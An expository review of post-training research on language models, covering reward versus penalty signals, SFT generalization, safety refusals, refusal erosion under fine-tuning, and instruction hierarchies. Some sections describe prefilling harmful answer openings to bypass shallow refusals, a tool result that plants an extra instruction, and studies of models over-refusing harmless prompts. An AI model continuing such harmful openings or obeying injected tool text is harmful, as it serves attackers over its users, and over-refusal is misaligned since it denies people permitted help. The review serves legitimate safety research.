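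The second model, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length before it answers or answer directly, and Zhu and colleagues trained it in the direct mode. On the MATH test set, negative-only training raised Pass@1 to 94.0 percent, compared with 93.9 for GRPO and 94.5 for the model in its reasoning mode without this training. Positive-only training did not bring out the model's reasoning ability and made some results worse.

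If the two kinds of training agree on average, such large differences need an explanation. Zhu and colleagues found that positive-only training quickly reduced the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. This can happen when the model draws one correct solution early by chance. Training makes that solution more probable, so the model draws it more often and reinforces it again, while equally good solutions become less probable. Penalties limit themselves, because a wrong answer that has become less likely is drawn, and therefore penalized, less often.

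Negative-only training depends on the model already being able to produce better answers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it refines what the model already knows rather than introducing entirely new behavior. Their two models were already strong at mathematics. Tang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models and got much less favorable results (*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2025).

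On the same mathematics model, either kind of feedback alone raised the training reward, but using both raised it further. At k = 32, negative-only training merely matched DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses both. On a model that had already learned long reasoning through SFT, training with either kind alone harmed the model. The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, learned to guess answers without working them out when it received only rewards. With only penalties, its reward fluctuated without steady progress, and its output eventually degenerated into garbled characters. Tang and colleagues explain that continual penalties moved probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones.

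They also varied the balance between rewards and penalties on the mathematics model. Stronger rewards sped up progress on the training problems but narrowed the range of solutions. Stronger penalties had the opposite effects. The best validation results came from weighting rewards half as much as penalties. Together, the two studies make a good case for including penalties, at least on problems with checkable answers, but penalties alone were enough only for some models.

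### Whether SFT memorizes and RL generalizes

Chu and colleagues (2025) put the claim "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" in the title of their paper. If it were true of the two methods in general, it would be a strong argument for feedback over imitation. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that the original comparison used synthetic tasks and demonstrations without long written reasoning, and that training stopped early in a later comparison on realistic mathematics problems.

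Researchers trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct final answers. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics but had improved little in other fields and had become worse at following instructions. When training continued for eight passes, results in other fields typically dipped, then recovered and ended above their starting point. Accuracy rose from 44.1 to 63.3 percent on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5 to 55.1 percent on a programming test. Accuracy at following instructions, which had fallen at first, rose from 64.2 to 68.9 percent.

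With the number of steps and the batch size fixed, a model trained for eight passes over 2,500 examples scored 59.9 percent on the science questions, while one trained for a single pass over all 20,480 scored 46.8 percent, so more training steps alone do not explain the gain.

The demonstrations mattered just as much. Training on lower-quality solutions from the NuminaMath dataset reduced the science score to 38.4 percent and the programming score to 20.4, both below the base model. Training on solutions to a simple arithmetic game, written out with all their false starts and checks, raised the scores to 53.0 and 43.8. The model had evidently learned a way of working through problems that carried over to other fields. Weaker models gained little from the same data and mostly learned to write longer answers.

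These experiments show that SFT can generalize without any negative feedback, which refutes the first half of the slogan as a general law. They provide less evidence about the second half because they mainly compare SFT models with their base models. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and RL directly and tried to give both methods the same amount of data.

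Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems. GRPO, the RL method, generated eight rollouts per problem, so an SFT dataset with one correct answer per problem has only about an eighth as many answers. Hou and colleagues built SFT datasets of different sizes, with answers from either the RL-trained model or the stronger Qwen3-14B. The largest datasets matched RL's full count, with 39,623 correct rollouts and 98,641 that ended in a wrong answer, and SFT trained the model to imitate all of them. The scores below are averages over 12 tests outside mathematics.

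| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 33.8 |
| RL | 43.8 |
| SFT, one correct answer per problem, by Qwen3-14B | 34.9 |
| SFT, one correct answer per problem, by the RL-trained model | 38.7 |
| SFT, about 138,000 rollouts by Qwen3-14B | 36.7 |
| SFT, about 138,000 rollouts by the RL-trained model | 43.7 |
| SFT, about 138,000 rollouts, 90 percent by the RL-trained model | 44.4 |

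SFT matched RL when trained on enough rollouts from the RL-trained model. Hou and colleagues also claim that the 90 percent mixture generalizes better, but the evidence is thin. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions alone, so a lead of 0.6 could easily be chance, and the team did not measure how much results vary between training runs. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

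Part of what looks like better generalization in the average may also be better compliance with a test's format. In the comparison with one correct answer per problem, about three-quarters of RL's lead over SFT on its own rollouts came from two related tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so guessing should score about 10 percent, but the model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1 percent. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in a form the scoring program could read.

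Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to its wider coverage of solution methods. They used another model to label the methods in the rollouts and identified 138, from modular arithmetic to proof by contradiction. The rollouts during RL covered 137. A dataset with eight rollouts per problem from the RL-trained model covered 132, and one with a single rollout per problem covered 101. When they left out rollouts with rare methods, the resulting model used those methods less often on other tests and solved fewer questions with them.

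Repetition did not replace this variety. Three passes over the 39,623 correct rollouts took nearly as much computation as one pass over the full set but led to lower scores outside mathematics. Ren and colleagues found repetition more useful than new examples, but the model in that comparison processed only an eighth as many solutions, counting repeats, as in their best run. The two findings are compatible if a model first needs several passes to absorb long solutions and then benefits from seeing more kinds of them.

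### Imitating wrong answers

More than 70 percent of the rollouts in the largest datasets ended in a wrong answer, and the model learned to reproduce every token of them. RL would have discouraged these answers, yet Hou and colleagues got the same average score as RL by training the model to imitate them. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that imitating wrong solutions can generalize to other fields better than imitating right ones.

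Tian and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems, sorted the solutions by whether the final answer matched the official one, and ran SFT on either the right solutions or the same number of wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.5 percent on mathematics either way. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 55.8 percent before training, 61.0 after training on right solutions and 73.1 after training on wrong ones. Across five models, scores on general reasoning tests averaged 12 points higher after training on wrong solutions than on right ones. When the researchers used solutions to MMLU questions instead, training on wrong ones gave an advantage of only 2 points on mathematics, and the two largest models showed no such advantage.

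A wrong final answer is weak evidence that the reasoning before it is wrong. Hou and colleagues had two models check 10,000 wrong rollouts from each dataset, and the models judged the intermediate reasoning entirely or mostly correct in 91 and 82 percent of cases. Some answers marked wrong may also have been correct. Tian and colleagues had a model classify the errors in 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions, and it put 71 percent of them in a category called "Evaluation System", a name that suggests problems with the marking more than with the reasoning. Tian and colleagues instead attribute the benefit of training on wrong solutions to their variety, which made the training loss fall more slowly and may have prevented overfitting. They may be right, but wrong solutions may also come from harder problems, which could be more instructive for other reasons.

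The group of eight rollouts shows how penalizing wrong answers and imitating them can both help. Suppose one valid step appears in both correct rollouts and in three of the wrong ones, while an error appears in four of the wrong ones. With weights of +0.75 for correct rollouts and −0.25 for wrong ones, the valid step gets 2 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = +0.75, and the error gets −1. Comparing rollouts within the group identifies the error even though the grader checked only final answers. SFT on all eight teaches both the valid step and the error, with weights of 5 and 4.

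Training on both the valid steps and the errors in a wrong answer is worthwhile if the valid steps are new to the model and the errors are not much worse than its own, which depends on who wrote the answer. If a model trains on a fair, unfiltered sample of its own answers, the average gradient is zero because the model already writes each step as often as it appears in the sample. The gains that Hou and Tian report must therefore come from a difference between the writer and the learner. In both studies, the writer was a more capable model, and even its failed solutions contained useful reasoning. RL has no such writer, so it needs a grader to identify which of the model's own answers it should move toward.

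This also limits what we can conclude from the nearly equal scores of 43.7 and 43.8, because the rollouts that made SFT as good as RL came from a model that RL had already trained, with penalties for its below-average answers. SFT passed on what that model had learned. The same number of rollouts from Qwen3-14B, which had not learned by trial and error from this base model, produced less than a third of RL's gain. Similarly, in Wei and Kim's proof, SFT could teach backtracking once RL had produced paths that contained it.

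In Hou's figures, imitating one correct answer per problem from the RL-trained model recovers about half of RL's ten-point gain, and the larger and more varied set recovers almost all the rest. That leaves little for negative feedback to contribute to the learner, provided that another model has already done the exploring. The figures do not measure how much negative feedback contributed to that exploring. Tang's experiments suggest that it can be essential there, since two of the three models went wrong when they trained only on their own correct answers.

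It is also hard to attribute the gain from the larger set to the wrong answers themselves. When Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 of them with new correct ones, the average score barely changed, from 43.7 to 43.4. This suggests that wrong answers were about as useful as correct ones in that setting. But nearly 90,000 wrong answers remained, so the test cannot show how a dataset of the same size would have performed with only correct answers.

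In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that RL's advantage lies in deciding whether to keep or revise an answer. They cite a study that varied the proportion of corrected mistakes in the SFT data. At every proportion, the trained models corrected a wrong first answer only 3 to 5 percent of the time. The models wrote phrases such as "Let me recheck" and then usually repeated themselves. In their own arithmetic experiments, Zhao and colleagues attribute most of RL's better generalization to improved decisions about when to revise.

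Their explanation is that a solution may run to hundreds of tokens, while the decision to revise it takes only a few, so a loss summed over tokens mostly reflects the solution. RL applies one score to the whole attempt, including the decision. This would give RL an advantage that neither broader data nor negative feedback alone explains. However, the argument considerably simplifies SFT by treating it as similar to a penalty for departing from a reference model. It is also in some tension with Ren and colleagues' finding that strong models can learn useful habits of checking and backtracking from demonstrations.

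A cleaner test of negative feedback would run RL twice from the same base model, once with penalties and once without. It would then use SFT to train fresh copies of the base model on equal numbers of rollouts from each run. If the copies differed, the penalties would have improved what the model discovered. If only the RL-trained models differed, the penalties would matter mainly for how a model learns from its own attempts. None of these studies separates the two effects this way.

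## What good examples teach about unsafe answers

The experiments on right and wrong rollouts mostly use mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Safety is harder to check, and the complaint about missing negative feedback is more serious there, because a model that has seen only good answers may not have learned which answers are dangerous. Whether it has depends on what "safe" means. It can mean that the model rarely writes abusive or dangerous text unprompted, which is a matter of habit, or that it can recognize a harmful request. Developers also want an assistant to decline harmful requests while still helping with harmless ones that look similar.

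### Habit, recognition and refusal

SFT on helpful answers can make a model's output less toxic even if the demonstrations don't mark abuse as bad, as long as they rarely contain it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained small models on clean web text mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. With 10 percent toxic data, the model's continuations scored 49.5 out of 100 for toxicity on Toxigen, a test built around statements about minorities. After SFT on general instructions and answers, the score fell to 37.6, and the score on a second test fell from 46.1 to 25.8.

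Language models can recognize some harm without any safety training. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on general instructions. When they asked the model whether it agreed with hateful claims, it tended to give safe answers, but when they told it to argue for the same claims, it often complied. On a separate set of malicious instructions, 44 of the first 50 answers were unsafe. The safe answers are weak evidence of recognition, since the model may only have learned that people usually answer "no" to such questions. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) measures recognition more directly. It reports that a model's internal activations, read at markers inserted into the text, distinguish harmful answers more and more clearly as the answer goes on. A model can therefore represent an answer as harmful internally and still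 continue it.

A dataset of only helpful answers doesn't teach a model to decline requests, because the rule "always comply" fits every example. The model also needs refusals or some other signal against complying, as well as harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, so that it learns where refusing should stop.

### Refusals as demonstrations

SFT demonstrations can include refusals, which gives defenders of SFT a strong reply to the complaint that it lacks negative feedback. To test how well this works, Bianchi and colleagues took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies, rephrased them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe answers, most of which were refusals. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary ones.

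Harmfulness, as scored by a separate model, began to fall with only 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, or about 2 to 5 percent of the data. Scores on three standard tests of reading and common sense stayed within a point of the original model's. Two other models, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, gave similar results. These are old models, but the experiment is enough to show that SFT can teach refusal.

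What the model learns also depends closely on the examples. A model trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than a model trained to refuse harmful instructions. And with 2,000 safety examples in its training data, LLaMA 7B responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The team chose these prompts because they sound dangerous, so the rate in ordinary use would be much lower. But such prompts test whether a model understands what is harmful or only reacts to words.

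### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Suppose every prompt about killing or shooting in the training data ends in a refusal, and no other prompt does. The rule "refuse when the prompt mentions killing or shooting" then fits the data perfectly. A model that learns this rule makes the same kind of mistake as one that learns that a country's capital is its largest city, and more examples of the same kind will not correct it. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) cites recent work that traces many safety failures to such overgeneralization from wording or meaning. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that existing remedies do little to explain why models trained with correct safety labels still reject harmless requests.

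One remedy needs no negative feedback: add a demonstration in which someone asks how to kill weeds and gets a helpful answer. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes this kind of safety training as a weighted sum:

loss = α × (loss on refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on helpful answers)

At α = 1, nothing in the training discourages refusal. Lowering α makes the model more willing to help in general, but the model can learn which requests to help with only from examples close to the boundary.

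In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) tested SFT with and without helpful examples on five models that can write Arabic. They measured refusals on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts. Training on refusals alone pushed all five models toward refusing everything. Three of them refused more than 80 percent of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30.

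Mixing in helpful answers restored much of the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts. Four models did best with 95 percent helpful answers and 5 percent refusals, while the fifth, Fanar, needed 20 percent refusals. With these mixtures, the models refused about 90 to 93 percent of harmful prompts and 14 to 23 percent of harmless ones. Fanar improved on both counts, as its refusal rate fell from 28.8 to 14.0 percent on harmless prompts and rose from 74.7 to 90.0 percent on harmful ones. Three of the other models became safer partly by refusing more prompts of both kinds.

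### Whether marking bad answers draws a better line

If SFT models struggle to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones because they lack negative feedback, preference training should help. Zbib and colleagues continued training with DPO on 20,000 pairs, which ranked a refusal above a harmful answer for harmful prompts and a helpful answer above a refusal for harmless ones. The training therefore gave negative feedback on both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. For the four models measured directly after DPO, the table gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, followed by the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

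| Model | Original | After mixed SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 13.7 / 89.5 |

After DPO, three models refused fewer prompts of both kinds, harmful and harmless, and Llama refused more of both, so no model improved on both. DPO seems to have changed the models' general readiness to refuse more than their ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The comparison somewhat favors SFT, because the team chose each SFT mixture from several based on its results on these same prompts. Results can also vary widely between runs. Two Llama models trained on another version of the preference pairs, with the data file ordered differently, refused 30 and 75 percent of harmless prompts.

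*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT and DPO in Hausa with Qwen2.5-7B, and DPO looks better at first. After SFT on 3,000 safe answers to harmful prompts, the model refused 40.5 percent of harmless prompts. With 10,000 examples, most of them uncorrected machine translations, it refused 24.5 percent. DPO brought the rate down to 11 percent in both cases. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model to refuse fluently and DPO teaches it when to refuse.

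The conclusion about fluency is well supported, since refusal quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.02 to 0.35 with the larger SFT dataset and fell back to 0.04 after DPO. The conclusion about when to refuse is doubtful. The original model already refused all 500 harmful test prompts, largely because it could hardly write Hausa, so training could not raise that rate. After DPO, the model's false refusals, helpfulness and fluency were all close to the original model's. The figures fit equally well with DPO having undone much of what SFT had changed.

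Preference training can also fail outright. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to stop a small Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one, the training metrics were nearly perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful prompts. This can happen because the DPO loss measures how much more likely the refusal has become, relative to the harmful answer, since training began. If the harmful answer starts out a million times as likely as the refusal, and DPO improves the refusal's relative odds a thousandfold, the harmful answer is still a thousand times as likely.

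The feedback also has to be about safety. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied DPO with general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Refusals of harmful prompts fell by 9.1 percentage points from the SFT checkpoint, and by 6.8 points in a model that had seen safety data near the end of pretraining.

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of good examples and preferences more cleanly, although for a different kind of quality. Seven experts on Islamic thought looked for prompts that existing models answered badly and prepared about 2,800 better answers. They also built about 5,400 preference pairs, using unacceptable model answers as the worse ones. In blind comparisons on 150 new prompts, expert judges preferred the SFT model, trained on the better answers, in 51.3 percent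 of judgments and the baseline in 14.4 percent. Adding the preference pairs had a much smaller effect. Judges preferred the model with both kinds of training in 28.0 percent of judgments and the SFT model in 20.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

However, these demonstrations were unusual because the experts wrote them after reading bad answers from several models, including the one they later trained. Their knowledge of that model's mistakes had already shaped the demonstrations, which may be why marking the mistakes as bad added so little.

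In these comparisons, SFT with well-chosen examples did better than the complaint about missing negative feedback would suggest. But they compared SFT with DPO, usually trained on a fixed set of pairs, and the Arabic and Hausa studies used models with at most nine billion parameters. None of the comparisons tested RL in which a grader penalizes the model's own harmful answers and needless refusals.

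### Why refusals fade

Many companies fine-tune an existing assistant for their own purposes after it has received safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that this can weaken refusals even when the new data are harmless. After one pass through Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the worst possible harmfulness score to 31.8 percent of 330 harmful requests. Adding 250 refusals to the data reduced this to 21.8 percent, and adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1 percent.

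The repaired model was still less safe than the original. Qi and colleagues suggest this is because the original learned its refusals partly from human feedback, while the repair used only SFT. That is possible, but they did not try a repair with feedback. The refusals that eroded had come partly from preference-based training, so their erosion doesn't show that refusals learned by SFT are especially fragile.

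The damage depends heavily on the model and the new task. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat to summarize conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 23.4 percent. Fine-tuning it on mathematics problems raised the rate only to 3.3 percent. Gemma 7B's rate hardly changed in either case.

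The 2024 paper attributes this fragility to refusal training changing mainly the first few tokens of an answer. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96 percent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the corresponding base model, which had no safety training, begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. It had already learned in pretraining how text continues after such an opening. A model can therefore appear safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal. The researchers also compared the probabilities that safety-trained and base models assign to harmful answers, and found that they differed mostly in the first few tokens.

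Ordinary tests miss this because harmful answers rarely get started. Suppose an answer to a harmful request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beginning harmfully and, once it has, a 90 percent chance of continuing that way. Fewer than one answer in 1,000 would then be harmful, even if training has not reduced that 90 percent at all. In the experiments, Llama 2 7B Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42 percent of cases after the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57 percent after the first 40.

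Supervised fine-tuning gives a model no direct guidance on partial answers missing from its demonstrations, and people don't naturally write refusals that start with half a harmful answer. But Qi and colleagues point out that RL has a similar gap. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, its rollouts almost never begin harmfully, so the grader has few harmful continuations to penalize.

As a remedy, the researchers trained the model on 256 recovery examples. Each one contains a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer, and a refusal. Half of the training samples leave out the harmful text, so the refusal comes immediately, and the other half include 1 to 100 tokens of it. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model learns to break off a harmful answer without learning to write one. The researchers also added ordinary instructions with the model's own earlier answers to keep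 its other behavior stable.

After this training, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent at five tokens and from 57.0 to 4.5 percent at 40. The model's win rate against a fixed reference model on general helpfulness fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. The model remained vulnerable to some other attacks and to fine-tuning on harmful data. Still, recovery examples are ordinary SFT with unusual prompts, and they repaired much of a weakness that the usual mixture of SFT and human feedback had left because it didn't cover such cases.

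The researchers also tested whether protecting the opening of an answer would preserve refusals during later fine-tuning. They added a constraint that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to their original values. After training on conversation summaries, the rate of harmful answers was 3.2 percent with the constraint, compared with 23.4 percent without it, and the summaries were almost as good.

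DPO has an advantage here because it directly lowers the probability of every token in a rejected answer, including later ones, but in practice its effect is uneven. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that presenting the training data in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and that the gain extended well beyond the opening of the answer. One plausible reason is that standard DPO's updates shrink as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows. If the first few tokens already produce a large gap, the updates have little effect on the rest.

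### Bad examples with a warning label

Training data can also show a model what is bad by including bad content with a label, as a programming textbook does when it prints insecure code under the words "do not use". Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested whether a language model learns the intended lesson from such examples. He fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on ordinary code mixed with one of several kinds of added material, then gave it new programming tasks where insecure code was a natural mistake.

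| Additional training material | Answers with insecure code |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with explicit warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the weaknesses, without code | 33.3% |
| Mentions in fiction or news | 23.3% |
| Explicitly secure code | 10.0% |

The model trained on warnings wrote insecure code almost as often as the model trained on the same kind of code without them, and it reproduced the warning format every time. This is unsurprising because the SFT loss raises the probability of the whole demonstrated answer, including both the warning and the insecure code. The words "do not use" are part of the text to imitate and do not reverse the sign of the loss. Recovery examples avoid this problem by leaving the harmful text out of the loss and training only on the reaction to it.

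The exact rates are less certain than the mechanism. They are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 test prompts per condition. With so few prompts, the 6.7-point gap between direct and warned exposure could plausibly be anything from 27 points in the warnings' favor to 13 points against them. Enkhbayar correctly reports no statistically significant difference, but this does not show that warnings have no effect. The study covers only code and models of up to three billion parameters, and it analyzes internal activations in a different model, Gemma 2 2B. Its main measure also counts an answer that prints insecure code under a warning the same as one that recommends the code, although the first is less dangerous.

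Labeling toxic text can work when the developer can later prompt the model with the opposite label. Li and colleagues tested a method in which each pretraining text begins with a statement that it is or is not toxic. At test time, the prompt starts with the nontoxic statement, so the model imitates the text that followed that statement in training. This reduced toxicity on Toxigen to 19.0, compared with 41.4 for a model trained on clean data without labels, but it barely helped on the second test.

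The main experiment by Li and colleagues seems to conflict with the study of warnings. They kept the amount of clean pretraining text constant and added up to 25 percent unlabeled toxic data. The table shows toxicity scores on two tests, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts.

| Training after pretraining | Clean data only | With 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 49.5 / 46.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 / 28.0 | 37.6 / 25.8 |
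| DPO | 38.9 / 29.7 | 27.5 / 13.0 |

After pretraining, the model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the one trained on clean text, just as Enkhbayar's model wrote more insecure code after training on insecure code. The model trained on toxic text became the less toxic of the two only after a further step, either fine-tuning or a prompt asking for respectful, nontoxic text. With the prompt, it scored 29.1 on Toxigen, and the model trained on clean text scored 32.1. Enkhbayar's main comparison includes no such step, so the two results do not conflict, although instructions to write secure code had no effect when he tried them separately. Training on bad text teaches a model to produce it, but may also make that behavior easier to suppress later.

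Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how the model represents toxicity. A model that has seen little abuse may encode it together with unrelated features, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those features too. Simple classifiers applied to the internal activations detected toxicity slightly better in the model with toxic pretraining data, by about one percentage point on average. The toxic data lowered final toxicity scores by only about two points with SFT, but by 11 and 17 points with DPO. This fits the idea that negative feedback can make use of what a model has learned about bad text, while imitation mostly cannot, although the two methods also used different data.

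Adding more toxic data did not keep helping, and some scores worsened again at 20 percent toxic data. The experiment used models of only about one billion parameters and a single source of abusive text, and it measured how the models spoke more than how they judged requests. On 200 prompts optimized to elicit harmful answers, the model with clean pretraining data complied 80 percent of the time and the model with toxic data 82 percent. The toxic data alone therefore did not make the model refuse more often. When the researchers also intervened on the models' activations during generation, the rates fell to 46 and 38.5 percent, respectively.

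## What instruction conflicts are and why demonstrations contain few of them

A refusal resolves one kind of conflict, where a user asks for something the developer has ruled out. Developers write many demonstrations for this case because the harm is obvious. Assistants also face conflicts over length, wording, language, facts and which task to carry out, but ordinary datasets contain far fewer examples of these.

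### Four kinds of conflict

A chatbot usually receives text from several sources. The system message holds general rules from the company that provides the model. A developer message comes from whoever built the application, a user message from the person using it, and a tool message from a search engine or another program. Some conflicts arise between sources of different rank. In one example from *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI training dataset (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026), the system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it.

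A single request can also contain incompatible demands. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for an email of exactly five sentences and, later in the same prompt, at least ten. Both demands come from the same person, so the model can't resolve the conflict by ranking the sources. He, Zhang and colleagues would prefer the model to point out the contradiction and ask which demand to follow.

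In other cases the request rests on a *false premise*. InstructGPT's developers asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and it replied that there was no clear answer but many theories. The explanation that the user asks for conflicts with the truth, not with anything else in the question, so the request counts as an instruction conflict only if the model also has to be truthful.

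Finally, two instructions may be possible but difficult to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words and not repeating any. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* calls this a soft conflict. To measure it, the researchers gave a model two of a prompt's instructions at a time and counted the answers that broke at least one. A prompt's conflict score is the total over all its pairs, adjusted for the number of instructions. The average score rose from 0.24 for prompts with two instructions to 2.03 for prompts with ten. The paper concludes that soft conflicts partly explain why models follow a smaller share of the instructions in long lists.

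The averages are weak evidence for this. Each instruction in a prompt with ten is paired with nine others, compared with one in a prompt with two, so the score would rise ninefold even if the typical pair were no harder to follow. It rose about 8.5-fold. Llama 3.3 70B followed 88 percent of instructions in prompts with two. If it failed on each independently, 23 percent of its answers would break at least one, which is close to the average score of 0.24. The scores may therefore reflect ordinary mistakes more than tension between instructions.

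### The feasible-set rule

An instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by source and determines which one prevails in a conflict. Guo and colleagues define theirs as a procedure. It starts with the set of all possible answers and goes down the ranks, from system to developer to user to tool. At each rank it keeps only the answers that satisfy the new instructions, unless that would leave none, in which case it ignores them. In symbols,

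B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i) if this set contains at least one answer; otherwise B(i) = B(i−1)

Here B(i) is the set of answers still allowed after rank i, and C(i) is the set of answers that satisfy the instructions at that rank.

Suppose the system message forbids revealing the PIN 2878, the developer message requires answers of exactly one sentence, and the user writes: "Explain how tides work in four sentences, and mention the moon." The user's request for four sentences conflicts with the developer message, which takes priority, so the model should ignore that part of the request. The user's other demands conflict with neither message and still apply. The model should therefore write one sentence that explains tides and mentions the moon, without revealing the PIN.

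This example handles the user's demands one at a time, which fits Guo and colleagues' verbal description. Their formula, however, combines everything a role asks for into one set. Taken literally, it would discard the user's whole message, including the question about tides, because an explanation can't have both one sentence and four, and no developer would want that. But handling demands one at a time requires an order among those of equal rank. If two such demands are "exactly five sentences" and "at least ten", the model keeps whichever it considers first, and the rule doesn't specify which that should be.

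The rule also has a gap in how it handles tool results. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* describes a test case in which a user asks about earbuds and a product description returned by a search tells the assistant to look up graphics cards too. The feasible-set rule would keep both instructions because the assistant can follow both. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, count following the second as a failure, because a tool result provides information and has no authority of its own to instruct the assistant. Guo and colleagues also call tool messages untrusted, but their formula doesn't capture this. A complete rule would have to specify which text counts as an instruction before ranking it.

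The rule also does not resolve the question about socks, because a model can write an explanation of why people should eat them. Only a higher-ranked instruction to be truthful would exclude such an answer. For soft conflicts, the rule keeps both demands, and the remaining problem is whether the model can follow both.

### Why ordinary datasets contain few conflicts

No one seems to have published a count of instruction conflicts, or even of system messages, across open SFT datasets. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) surveys 103 instruction datasets and gives statistics on their release dates, licenses, data categories, construction methods, languages and domains, but not on conflicts or system messages. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) note that many models support system messages but few of their creators have published details of the training data. The claim that conflicts are scarce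 is therefore an inference from how people make datasets, although a fairly strong one.

People who write prompts normally ask for things that can be done. A conflict of rank also requires two parties who want different things, and a single author who writes both the system message and the user's request has little reason to make them disagree. Real users, however, may contradict themselves by accident when they write long instructions. He et al. describe conflicting constraints as common in complex prompts for this reason, but they do not measure how often these conflicts occur.

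Dataset builders then remove many of the contradictions that remain. The test set described in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* shows how thorough this filtering can be. A program draws ten instructions for each prompt and checks every new one against those already chosen. Required and forbidden keywords must not overlap, and an instruction to write at least three paragraphs can't be combined with a limit below 30 words. If the program can't find compatible settings for an instruction, it draws a different one. This is sensible for a test of obedience, because nobody can follow contradictory instructions, but an SFT dataset made in the same way would contain no examples of how to handle them.

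Many system messages are also too general to conflict often with what users ask. Mu and colleagues point to SlimOrca, an open dataset whose system messages tell the model that it is an AI assistant and should give a detailed and long answer. Such a message may clash with a request for a one-word reply, but only by chance. The system messages they collected from real applications contained an average of 5.1 specific, checkable rules, so user requests can conflict with them in many more ways. System messages like these were hard to get. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) cites the lack of any known large, public and representative dataset of system prompts, and uses prompts that GPT-3.5 wrote from the names and descriptions of 26,000 custom chatbots.

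Even when a prompt contains a conflict, the demonstrator has to know which instruction to follow. Without a written policy, demonstrators will choose differently, and SFT will train the model to reproduce their inconsistent choices.

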